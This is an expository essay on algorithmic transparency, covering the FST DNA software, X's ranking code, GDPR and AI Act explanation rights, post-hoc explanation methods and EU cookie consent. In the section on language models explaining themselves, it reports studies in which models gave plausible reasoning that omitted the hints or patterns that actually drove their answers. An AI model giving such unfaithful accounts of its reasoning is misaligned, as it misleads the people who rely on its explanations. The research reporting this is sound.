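Defendants in New York were in that position for years. The city's medical examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people, and investigators used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. It compares two explanations of the evidence *E*, one in which the defendant contributed to the sample (*H*p) and one in which the defendant did not (*H*d):

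LR = Pr(*E* | *H*p) / Pr(*E* | *H*d).

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the defendant, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the defendant's favor. FST calculates a ratio at each of up to 15 places in the genome and multiplies the ratios together.

The office refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a court order of confidentiality, until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. The experts found a function, never disclosed by the office, that added up how common the observed DNA variants at each place in the genome were in the population. If the total reached 97 percent in any of four reference populations, the function dropped that place from the calculation. Errors in the data sometimes produced impossible totals above 100 percent, and the office had chosen to discard the affected places instead of correcting the errors. If fourteen places give a combined ratio of 5 and the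 fifteenth gives 0.1, the full result is 0.5, which slightly favours the defence, but without the fifteenth place it is 5, which favours the prosecution.

The judge later unsealed the code, and the news organisation ProPublica published it. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran the code with the function on and off, using samples of known origin from the office's validation study. The function deleted data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7 percent. They then compared each of 40 affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to it. FST wrongly favoured a match in 23 of these 28,000 comparisons, whether the function was on or off. But the number of wrong matches that the office would have described as at least "moderate" support rose from five to nine.

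The function changed many calculations but few verdicts. The research team included defence lawyers and an expert witness, but it found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to harm defendants, and anyone can repeat its tests on the public code. The office's explanation for not reporting the change is harder to accept. One of its directors swore in 2017 that the change had not affected the program's methodology, so the office did not have to submit it to the state commission that had approved FST.

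Code disclosure worked here because people had written the faulty rule into the code, where an expert could see it. Testing from outside would probably have missed the function, because there is no independently known correct ratio to compare with FST's result. To measure the damage, the researchers also needed a working copy and samples with known contributors. The case supports Kroll and colleagues' view that disclosure is not sufficient, but in practice it counts against their view that disclosure is not necessary, since the office had built in none of the alternatives they recommend.

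### What X published in 2023 and 2026

Social media companies face similar demands to show how they rank posts. In March 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, published much of the code behind its main feed. A learned model with about 48 million weights estimated the probability that a user would take each of ten actions on a post, such as liking it or replying. The program then multiplied each probability by a fixed number that employees had chosen and added up the results:

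score = *m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₂*p*₂ + … + *m*₁₀*p*₁₀.

Twitter published these multipliers. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75, and a report of abuse for −369. Readers could learn from them that a reply the author engaged with counted as much as 150 likes. Readers also found code that labelled posts by whether Elon Musk had written them. Twitter's engineers said they used the label only for statistics, and soon deleted it.

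The company withheld the model's weights and training data, so outsiders knew how much a reply counted but could not calculate which posts the system predicted would get replies.

In the new code X published in January 2026, a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, estimates the probabilities from the user's past behaviour. X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules. Some rules remain, including filters for blocked accounts and a penalty for showing the same author repeatedly. The program still multiplies the probabilities and adds the results, but X left out the file with the multipliers, citing security. The January release also omitted the transformer's trained weights. Without these weights, the transformer is like Karpathy's small model before training and ranks posts more or less at random.

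The 2026 code is shorter and easier to follow than the 2023 code, but it reveals less about why a post appears because most of the logic has moved from the code into the weights. Either release might well satisfy a law that required X to publish its source code. Such a law would have produced less information in 2026, even if X had been equally willing to comply. Publishing the weights would let researchers run the ranker on invented users, but the published copy would go out of date each time X retrained the model.

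### Matching the disclosure to the system

A drafter can start by asking where the decision rule is, and whether people would exploit it if they knew it.

| System | Disclosure that fits | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Short written rule, such as the court score | The rule itself, and how often its predictions come true for each group | Whether the points are fair |
| Large hand-written program, such as FST | Code for every version, a copy that outsiders can run, and error rates on known samples | Whether the office runs the version it published |
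| Learned model that predicts something checkable, such as fraud | Error rates and test access for the public; weights and training data for an auditor | Behaviour on untested inputs and after retraining |
| Learned model that ranks, such as X's | The multipliers and test access; weights for researchers | Effects that appear only with real users |
| Rule that people would evade, such as the choice of tax audits | A commitment in advance, and full access for a confidential auditor | Whether the auditor is competent and independent |

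Error rates are useful only for systems whose answers can later be marked right or wrong. Matthews and colleagues could count FST's mistakes because laboratory staff had mixed the samples and knew what they contained. A social media feed has no correct order, so a researcher studying X needs test access instead. With it, the researcher could, for example, submit two posts that differ only in political slant and compare their scores.

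Error rates also depend on who chooses the cases. The medical examiner designed FST's validation study, and the function deleted data in almost a quarter of its samples, which the office told no one. Publishing the samples with the results lets an outsider repeat the count. New York City later took a similar approach to hiring software, requiring employers to have it independently audited for bias without requiring them to publish its code.

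Unlimited test access can let someone learn how to get a good score or build an imitation of the model, so a regulator may have to limit queries or restrict heavy testing to accredited researchers. Test access also addresses part of the vendors' objection to Int. 1696, since a company can let people run a program without handing over the code. The law professor Ellen Goodman, who helped prepare testimony for the 2017 hearing, told Government Technology that independent audits for bias would not require public code, and that cities could require transparency in their contracts from the start.

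Whatever a law requires agencies to disclose, it has to tie the disclosure to the program actually in use. An agency could do this easily by publishing a short digital fingerprint of each version it runs. An auditor who receives a copy can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches. The medical examiner took FST offline soon after its launch in April 2011 and brought it back in June with changes. Comparing fingerprints would have shown at once that the program was no longer the one the state commission had approved, although auditors would have needed the code to see what had changed.

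## Requiring explanations of automated decisions

People whom a bank turns down usually want to know why and what they could do about it, rather than read the bank's source code. A 1995 European directive gave people the right to learn the "logic involved" in any automatic processing of their data. Edwards and Veale (2018) write in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that even lawyers paid the right little attention and that hardly anyone went to court over it. Credit scores at the time were mostly sums of points, like the American court score, so there was usually a logic to describe. The EU kept the wording in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, when some lenders were already using learned models.

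### What the text promises

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a statute allows them or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give their view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation of the decision, which appears only in Recital 71, part of a preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding. Article 15, which is binding, lets a person who faces such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

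Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that Article 15 might cover only a general description of the system, which a company could write before deciding anyone's case. Edwards and Veale found Article 15 more promising than Article 22, but thought that nobody could firmly derive a right to an explanation from the mixture of texts. They also expected Article 22 to apply rarely, because a person signs off on most important decisions, if only nominally. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reduced that obstacle in 2023 by holding, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

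### A refusal over ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) settled most of the remaining dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

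An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The bureau supplied nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the formula gave each fact about her, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

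The CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, however complex the system. It held that neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not apply a provision that generally refused access in such cases.

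The ruling makes explanations easier to read but harder for the recipient to check. The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score, whereas a recipient has to trust a short plain-language statement unless a regulator or judge checks it. There was good reason to check in CK's case, because the score she received contradicted the one that had lost her the contract.

### Article 86 and the amendments of 2026

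Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes it as covering decisions that rely on systems from the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring. The organisation using the system must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even when a person makes the final decision. But the organisation, such as a bank, may have rented the model and be unable to inspect it. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the model's provider to supply documentation and guidance on interpreting the output.

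The Council adopted amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. The tracker's entry on the deal behind them, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, mentions fixed starting dates for Article 26(11), the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and whether those dates also apply to it is unclear.

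The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. The member states seem to have dropped that change from an early draft of their joint position, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the removal. They settled their position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The GDPR therefore still reads as it did when the CJEU interpreted it.

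### How software explains a decision after the fact

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns €20,000 a year and has saved €4,000. If the model has millions of weights, nobody can find the reason by reading them. The lender can instead run a second program that probes the model and reports on this one decision. Computer scientists call the report a post-hoc explanation because the second program works after the decision and does not simplify the model.

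One kind of report, a feature attribution, divides the responsibility for a decision among the facts about the person. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most influence, and presents the weights as the explanation. Another method, SHAP, compares the applicant with reference people. It changes a reference person's facts to the applicant's one at a time, records how each change affects the output, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

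The arithmetic is easy to follow on a model simple enough to write down. Suppose the lender grants a loan (output 1) to anyone with an income of at least €30,000 or savings of at least €10,000, and refuses everyone else (output 0). Take as the reference someone who earns €40,000 and has saved €15,000. If SHAP switches income first, nothing changes, because the savings are still sufficient. Switching savings then takes the output from 1 to 0. In the opposite order, the switch in income makes the difference. Each fact therefore gets an average of −½. Other reference people give other answers:

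| Reference person | Share of income | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Earns €40,000, has saved €15,000 | −½ | −½ |
| Earns €40,000, has saved €4,000 | −1 | 0 |
| Earns €20,000, has saved €15,000 | 0 | −1 |

All of these calculations are correct for the same model and the same refusal. Real software averages over many reference people, so the lender's choice of group affects the result.

The other common report is a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, the software looks for the nearest alternative *x′* with a different outcome:

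minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The applicant above could earn €10,000 more a year or save another €6,000. Which change counts as "nearer" depends on how the distance *d* weighs a euro of income against a euro of savings, and whoever sets up the search also chooses that weighting.

### Choosing among true explanations

Realistic data offers far more explanations to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a standard set of German credit records, which has only 20 facts per person. Four attribution methods explained the same prediction by the same model in markedly different ways. On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed in 94 percent of cases, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model.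 On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model that was 96 percent accurate were hard to tell from its explanations of the same model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues accept that methods for explaining a model's decisions are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. A bank and a customer it has refused have opposing interests, because the customer may use the explanation to challenge the bank. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. There is no mathematically unique true reason for a decision, so the bank can, without lying, choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. An examiner who is allowed to run the model could check whether the explanation is consistent with it. But Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner would then do better to ignore the explanation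 and test the model directly, for example for discrimination.

The argument is stronger against attributions than against counterfactuals. The claim that savings counted for half of a refusal has no meaning apart from the reference group, whereas anyone who can run the model can check whether the bank would have lent to someone with €10,000 in savings. The bank still decides which true counterfactual to mention. If a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal, a bank that fears a discrimination claim will prefer to mention savings.

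A counterfactual explanation can also stop being true while the applicant is acting on it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She increases her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34 with $14,000. A complex model may refuse her again, because her age and income have also changed and more money does not necessarily help. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders state the range within which their advice holds. For a simple model trained on German credit data, their sample notice advises the applicant to save 100 marks and warns that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account.

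Rao (2025) raises a more general objection in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, since a short program that matched the model everywhere would itself be a short version of the model. Rao suggests that some regulatory proposals therefore demand the impossible. That would be a serious problem for a law requiring a simple and exact explanation of a whole model. But Article 15 concerns a decision about one person, and Rao also finds that explanations of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there.

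### A true reason that leaves a family refused

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations that are true but useless. In one test case, a family applying for American public housing has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight language model, received the rules and the application and explained that the assets were above the limit, citing the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

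One change was enough to satisfy the lender's rule in the earlier example because it accepted people on either of two grounds. The housing rule refuses people on either of two grounds, so the family has to remove both. Arunkumar generalises this to any set of fixed rules. Let *R*₁, *R*₂, … be the smallest sets of facts that each guarantee a refusal, leaving out whatever the person is applying for, and let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites and the person could change. Changing those facts can reverse the decision only if *C* shares at least one fact with every *R*. Here *R*₁ contains only the assets and *R*₂ only the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets omits a change the family needs to make.

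The study used seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for food assistance, student aid and public housing in the United States. From each set, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several independent reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions, answering each prompt five times. The eleven smallest models handled all the cases, and the larger ones handled only those with several reasons. A program worked out from the rules whether changing the cited facts could reverse each refusal.

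When a refusal had several reasons, this was possible for 92 to 99 percent of the explanations from each of the five strongest models, but only 23 to 70 percent of those from the eleven smallest. Even the strongest averaged 84 percent when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 percent would have left the applicant refused.

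Ordinary correctness ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. Other language models, acting as judges, gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. But when Arunkumar asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one ranked a useful explanation above a useless one about 97 percent of the time. Changing the instructions to ask for every rule behind the refusal also improved all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by between 14 and 61 percentage points.

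These figures probably make the models' explanations look more useful than they were, because an explanation counted as useful if any change to the facts it cited would work, even one it never suggested. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, the changes they proposed worked as written in only 8 to 56 percent of explanations. The applications were artificial combinations of facts, however, so the results do not show how many real families get bad advice.

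The study tested fixed rules, not learned models. An agency with fixed rules can compute every reason for a refusal and give the list to whoever writes the letter, so it has little excuse for leaving one out. A lender with a learned model has no such list. It faces the same risk that one change will not be enough to reverse a refusal, as well as the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe.

### When a language model explains itself

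A language model that makes a decision itself, such as how to sort job applications, can also write out its reasoning. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning matches what drove the answer by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent.

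Both experiments used old models, and current ones may give more complete explanations. But Arunkumar cites work up to 2026 in which language models' explanations still often leave out factors that influenced the answer. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a company could not safely pass on a model's own explanation without testing it. It could test the explanation as the researchers did, by changing the supposed reason, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes.

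### The burden on the person refused

Even a perfect explanation helps only the people who ask for it. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned that the search for a right to explanation might encourage a "transparency fallacy", the illusion of a remedy where little has improved. They gave their reasons in a 2018 article. Requests for one's own data take so much time and persistence that mostly journalists and insiders have used them well. Discrimination may be visible only in decisions about many people, which a single refused applicant can't see, and an explanation comes after the harm.

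CK's case supports the first of these points. Her dispute was over a phone contract worth €10 a month. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she won in the Austrian court, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Most people would have switched to another phone company instead of pursuing the case. The ruling should shorten later disputes, since companies can no longer answer with a phrase about equal weighting. It doesn't address discrimination that is visible only across many decisions, for which Edwards and Veale suggest requiring companies to assess a system's risks before using it.

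### Other ways to give reasons

For decades, American lenders have given applicants reasons for refusing them credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The reasons must concern factors the lender actually considered, and it cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. These "adverse-action notices" put less of the burden on the applicant than the GDPR does.

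They still leave the lender some discretion. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender pick the main reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. In the SHAP example, this choice of reference group changed the answers. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. That is sensible for a letter, but an applicant with five independent obstacles might not learn about all of them. The notices work best as a check for errors. If the stated reason is a missed payment and the applicant never missed one, they know what to dispute.

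A lender could also avoid the problem by using a model that people can read, such as a short points table. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models, which are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data are tables of facts about people. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to readable models, though they knew of no research on such models where the parties have opposing interests. The two-part lending rule above still has several counterfactuals and attributions, but an applicant who can see the rule doesn't need the lender to choose among them. Readable models are less promising for photographs or free text, and a published rule is easier to game.

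The CJEU's suggestion to tell people what change in their data would have altered the result is easier for lenders to follow because it works with any model they can run. How useful this is depends on what the person wants to do. The data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. Learning that an older applicant would have got the contract would not show CK anything she could change, but it may give her grounds to contest the decision, which the CJEU treats as the main purpose of the right. The suggestion doesn't specify which change the company has to disclose. A regulator could settle that by asking companies to list every change to a single fact that would have reversed the decision, including facts the person cannot change.

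### Whether the right failed

EU lawmakers in 1995 and 2016 seem to have assumed that an automated decision has a logic that someone can state. Many learned models have no such logic, and a law requiring "the true reason" for each decision might have been impossible to obey. The vaguer wording they chose allowed the CJEU to demand something companies can provide. For about seven years the right was almost useless to people like CK, mainly because nobody knew what it required and companies could plead trade secrets. Better knowledge of machine learning would not by itself have prevented either problem.

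Interpretation has therefore made the right to an explanation a workable way to learn which data a company used and to contest a mistake. The case that it helps people get a different decision is weaker, and it was never well suited to preventing discrimination. How much good it does depends on how many people ask for an explanation, act on it and get a better result. Edwards and Veale expected few people to ask, but that prediction is still mostly untested.

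To give people explanations they can act on, a law would have to require more than the GDPR does. The company would have to name every independent ground for refusal that it can identify, state how long and within what limits its advice holds, and admit when no change would help. Such cases may be common. In the three benefit programmes Arunkumar studied, 45 to 86 percent of the possible refusals with several reasons rested on facts that applicants could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. Applicants in that position need to be told, so that they can avoid reapplying or challenge the rule itself.

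## Relying on users to consent to tracking

European law on online tracking puts a heavier burden on individuals than the right to an explanation, which helps only the people who ask for one. Websites must get a visitor's consent before storing most kinds of data on the visitor's phone or computer. They usually ask through a cookie banner, so someone who opens twenty new sites in a week may have to answer twenty times.

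### What a cookie does

A web server cannot by itself link two requests from the same person. In 1994 Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, invented the cookie to solve this. The server sends a short piece of text with a page, and the browser stores it and returns it with every later request to that server. The text might be `lang=de`, which sets the site's language to German and may be shared by millions of browsers, or `id=8f3a2c`, which can identify one browser among 16 million, since six characters with 16 possible values each give 16⁶ combinations.

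Tracking across sites is possible because a page often contains parts from several companies. A newspaper's page may include an advertisement that the browser fetches from an advertising company's server. That server sets its own cookie and usually receives the name of the site showing the advertisement. If the reader later opens a recipe site that uses the same advertising company, the browser returns the same `id`, and the company can add the visit to its record. Shops take part too. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists Facebook, Google, Pinterest, Snapchat and TikTok among the companies that receive data about visitors to the clothing retailer Zalando.

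### A rule about devices

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002, regulates storing information on a user's device or reading information already there, whether or not the information is personal. It does not mention tracking. The preamble describes the device as part of the user's private sphere and names spyware and hidden identifiers among the threats to it. The article exempts storage whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, and storage that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested, such as a shopping basket.

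Suppose a library wants to know how many people visit its website each day. It could store a cookie that contains only the word `counted` and expires at midnight, and then count the requests that arrive without one. All the cookies would be identical, so nobody could use them to follow anyone. The library would still need consent, because it can show people its catalogue without counting them. In a joint opinion in 2012, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a site's own visitor statistics were unlikely to threaten privacy, but that the Directive had no exemption for them.

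The problem persists more than a decade after that opinion. Readers who open the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about simplifying privacy rules, first have to answer a banner about collecting "aggregated, anonymous data" on visitors. Such counting is not always harmless, though. EDRi points out in *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* that a site can collect and keep detailed records on each device and aggregate them only when it writes the report.

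Other kinds of tracking are harder to detect. An online shop might send its customers' scrambled email addresses and purchases from its own server to an advertising network, which matches the addresses to its accounts. Article 5(3) does not cover this transfer because it doesn't involve the customers' devices. The GDPR does, but an outsider monitoring the browser would not see the transfer.

A site can also recognise a browser without storing anything on it. In fingerprinting, a script reads details such as the screen size, time zone and installed fonts, which can be unique in combination, as a birth date and ZIP code can. The data protection authorities concluded in 2014 that Article 5(3) covers fingerprinting because the script reads information from the device, but the technique leaves no file for a user to delete or an inspector to find.

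### From notice to consent

The 2002 text allowed sites to store data if they told users about it and gave them the right to refuse. A site could do this in its privacy policy, which few people read. In 2009 the EU amended the Directive to require the user's consent. The new preamble suggested that people could consent through their browser settings where this was "technically possible and effective". But the popular browsers accepted cookies by default, so an unchanged setting did not show that the user had chosen it, and the Directive did not require browser makers to offer anything better. So when national laws took effect, from 2011 onwards, websites wrote their own notices. Britain's regulator accepted implied consent in 2012, and many banners simply stated that anyone who kept reading had agreed.

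The GDPR raised the standard for consent in May 2018. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, people must give it through a clear action, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. This standard applies to cookies because the ePrivacy Directive uses the definition of consent from general data protection law. In a 2019 case about the online lottery company Planet49, the CJEU confirmed that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, even if the stored data are not personal.

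Neither law mentions banners, and a site that stores only what its service needs doesn't have to ask for consent. The software-hosting site GitHub removed its non-essential cookies in December 2020, which let it remove its banner too. Most commercial sites preferred to ask for consent. Martin Degeling and colleagues checked the most popular sites in each EU country and found that about 62 percent showed a cookie notice by the end of May 2018, 16 percentage points more than in January.

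### What researchers found on real websites

The design of a consent banner strongly affects how people answer it. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues reported three experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors accepted more tracking when the notice offered only yes or no than when it listed categories or companies, and highlighting a button or ticking boxes in advance had a large effect on their choices. Utz and colleagues concluded that if sites fully followed the GDPR's principles, fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively allow third-party cookies. That figure is low partly because many visitors ignored the notices rather than refusing.

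Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested eight common consent pop-up designs on 40 people in 2020. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices to that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the effects were in the same direction as the German result.

Nouwens and colleagues also measured how many sites met the legal minimum, which they defined as requiring explicit consent, making it as easy to reject as to accept, and leaving optional boxes unticked. Of 680 popular British sites that used one of the five leading suppliers of banners, 11.8 percent met it. In 2025 Nouwens led a study of some 254,000 sites in 31 European countries. About 67 percent had banners, and only 15 percent of these met the minimum, mostly because the others lacked a way to reject.

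Refusing consent does not always stop tracking either. In 2020, Célestin Matte and colleagues tested 560 sites that used the advertising industry's consent standard. They suspected at least one violation on 54 percent of the sites, and 27 sites recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. Dino Bollinger and colleagues examined nearly 30,000 sites in 2022 and found that 21 percent created cookies that the visitor had rejected. In 2024, Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues examined 97,000 sites and found that 65 percent of those with a reject option probably collected data anyway.

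These figures do not show that the problem got three times worse between 2022 and 2024, because Bollinger's sample included only sites with banners from certain suppliers. Both teams also used machine learning to guess what each cookie was for, and the later study had to find the "reject" button on banners of every design. But the classification errors would have to be enormous for refusal to be reliable. In 2021, Emmanouil Papadogiannakis and colleagues looked beyond ordinary cookies to fingerprinting and the ways companies match their identifiers for the same person. More than three quarters of the tracking they measured happened before visitors had answered the banner or after they had rejected everything.

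### Three signals that browsers could send

A consent signal is a browser setting that sends the user's choice about tracking to every site, so that each site would not have to ask. Engineers have tried this three times.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. Sites would publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read, and the browser would compare them with the user's preferences. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 relied on a short version of the policy, a string of codes sent with a cookie, and blocked third-party cookies if the codes were missing or unsatisfactory.

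P3P's designers assumed that sites would describe themselves truthfully and that other browsers would adopt the system, but few did. Internet Explorer also ignored codes it did not recognise, so a site could get its cookies accepted by sending text that was not a valid code. Google sent the sentence "This is not a P3P policy!" In 2010 Pedro Leon and colleagues collected the codes of 33,139 sites and found errors in about a third.

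Do Not Track let users object to tracking through a browser setting. The browser sent `DNT: 1` with each request, and the site was supposed to act on it. Browser makers began to add the setting in 2011, assuming that public pressure or industry agreement would lead sites to respect it. A W3C group then argued for years about what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed users' choices. California passed a law in 2013 that required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but still allowed them to ignore it. The W3C group closed in January 2019, and Firefox has since removed the setting.

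Global Privacy Control (GPC), which appeared in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, with the browser sending `Sec-GPC: 1`. But California's privacy law gives residents the right to stop companies from selling or sharing their data, and its regulations require companies to treat the signal as a request to stop. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it, among other things, of ignoring the signal.

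According to Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, companies now have to honour GPC in twelve states, and from January 2027 California will require every browser to offer such a signal. The computer scientist Sebastian Zimmeck, who founded GPC, puts the number of sites that implement it at 385,000 or more in Zimmeck, in *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*

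Legal force has not made every site comply with Global Privacy Control (GPC). In 2023 and 2024, Zimmeck and other researchers tested sites that they thought the Californian law covered, and fewer than half opted visitors out completely. Still, a regulator can fine a company for ignoring GPC, which nobody could do for Do Not Track, and the single bit that the browser sends is easy to test.

Global Privacy Control was designed for American law, under which companies may generally track people until they object. In the EU, silence counts as refusal, so a browser signal that only refuses tracking would be useful mainly if it also stopped sites from asking for consent. Using a signal to give consent is more difficult, because consent has to be specific and informed, and someone who ticks a browser box in January cannot know which companies a site will work with in June.

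EDRi proposes that each site first declare its purposes and partners in machine-readable form, and that the user's software then reply. This is close to P3P, except that the law would require sites to make the declaration. P3P's history suggests that the law would also have to require the declaration to be true.

### The Commission's signal and the Council's refusal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws published alongside changes to the AI Act. The Commission acknowledged "consent fatigue" and proposed adding two articles to the GDPR. *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact* (Schöttle and Calabro, 2025) goes through them point by point.

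Article 88a would have moved the rule on storing personal data on devices into the GDPR. It would have kept consent as the general requirement, along with the two older exemptions, and added exemptions for a site's own aggregated audience counts and for security measures. Sites would have had to let people refuse with a single click, and could not have asked again for six months. According to Bruegel, the Commission expected that half of private websites and 80 percent of public ones would not need a banner after its changes, though these shares include sites that already had no banner.

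Under Article 88b, websites would have had to accept consent and refusal "through automated and machine-readable means" and respect the choice, and large browser makers would have had to provide the setting. The Commission exempted media companies to protect their advertising income. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, reports that the duties would have begun after 24 months for websites and after 48 months for browser makers. Sites might therefore have had to respect the signal for two years before most browsers were obliged to send it.

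The proposal also addressed a banner flaw that Schöttle and Calabro describe. A site can remember a refusal only by storing it, usually in a cookie, so people who delete their cookies after each session see the same banners again. EDRi worries that the six-month rule could lead sites to store a persistent identifier for everyone who refuses. A cookie containing only `refused` and the month would be enough, but the proposal did not limit sites to that.

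In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the signal as a step towards reducing consent fatigue, according to PPC Land. They opposed several of the Commission's other changes, including a narrower definition of personal data.

Tar and Newman's *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus* (2026) reports, however, that on 8 June a majority of member states' ambassadors wanted the signal deleted and asked for a study of its economic effects. Three days later the Council's presidency explained the deletion in a note to governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), citing too little evidence about the effects on the economy and on rights, the lack of an impact assessment, and unspecified technical challenges. The presidency also dropped Article 88a and put a longer list of exemptions into the ePrivacy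 Directive instead. That gave EDRi the single rule on devices it had asked for, but without the signal.

Industry had lobbied hard against Article 88b. Google called the signal a "proven-failed architecture" in a submission that Heer (2026) quotes from press coverage in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*. That is a fair description of P3P and Do Not Track, but companies could disregard those signals and would have to obey this one. The trade body IAB Europe argued in its *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* that a choice made in the browser lacks context, since the site cannot explain that advertising pays for its free service. This is a better argument, at least about consent, which the GDPR requires to be informed, but a person who wants no tracking from anyone needs much less context.

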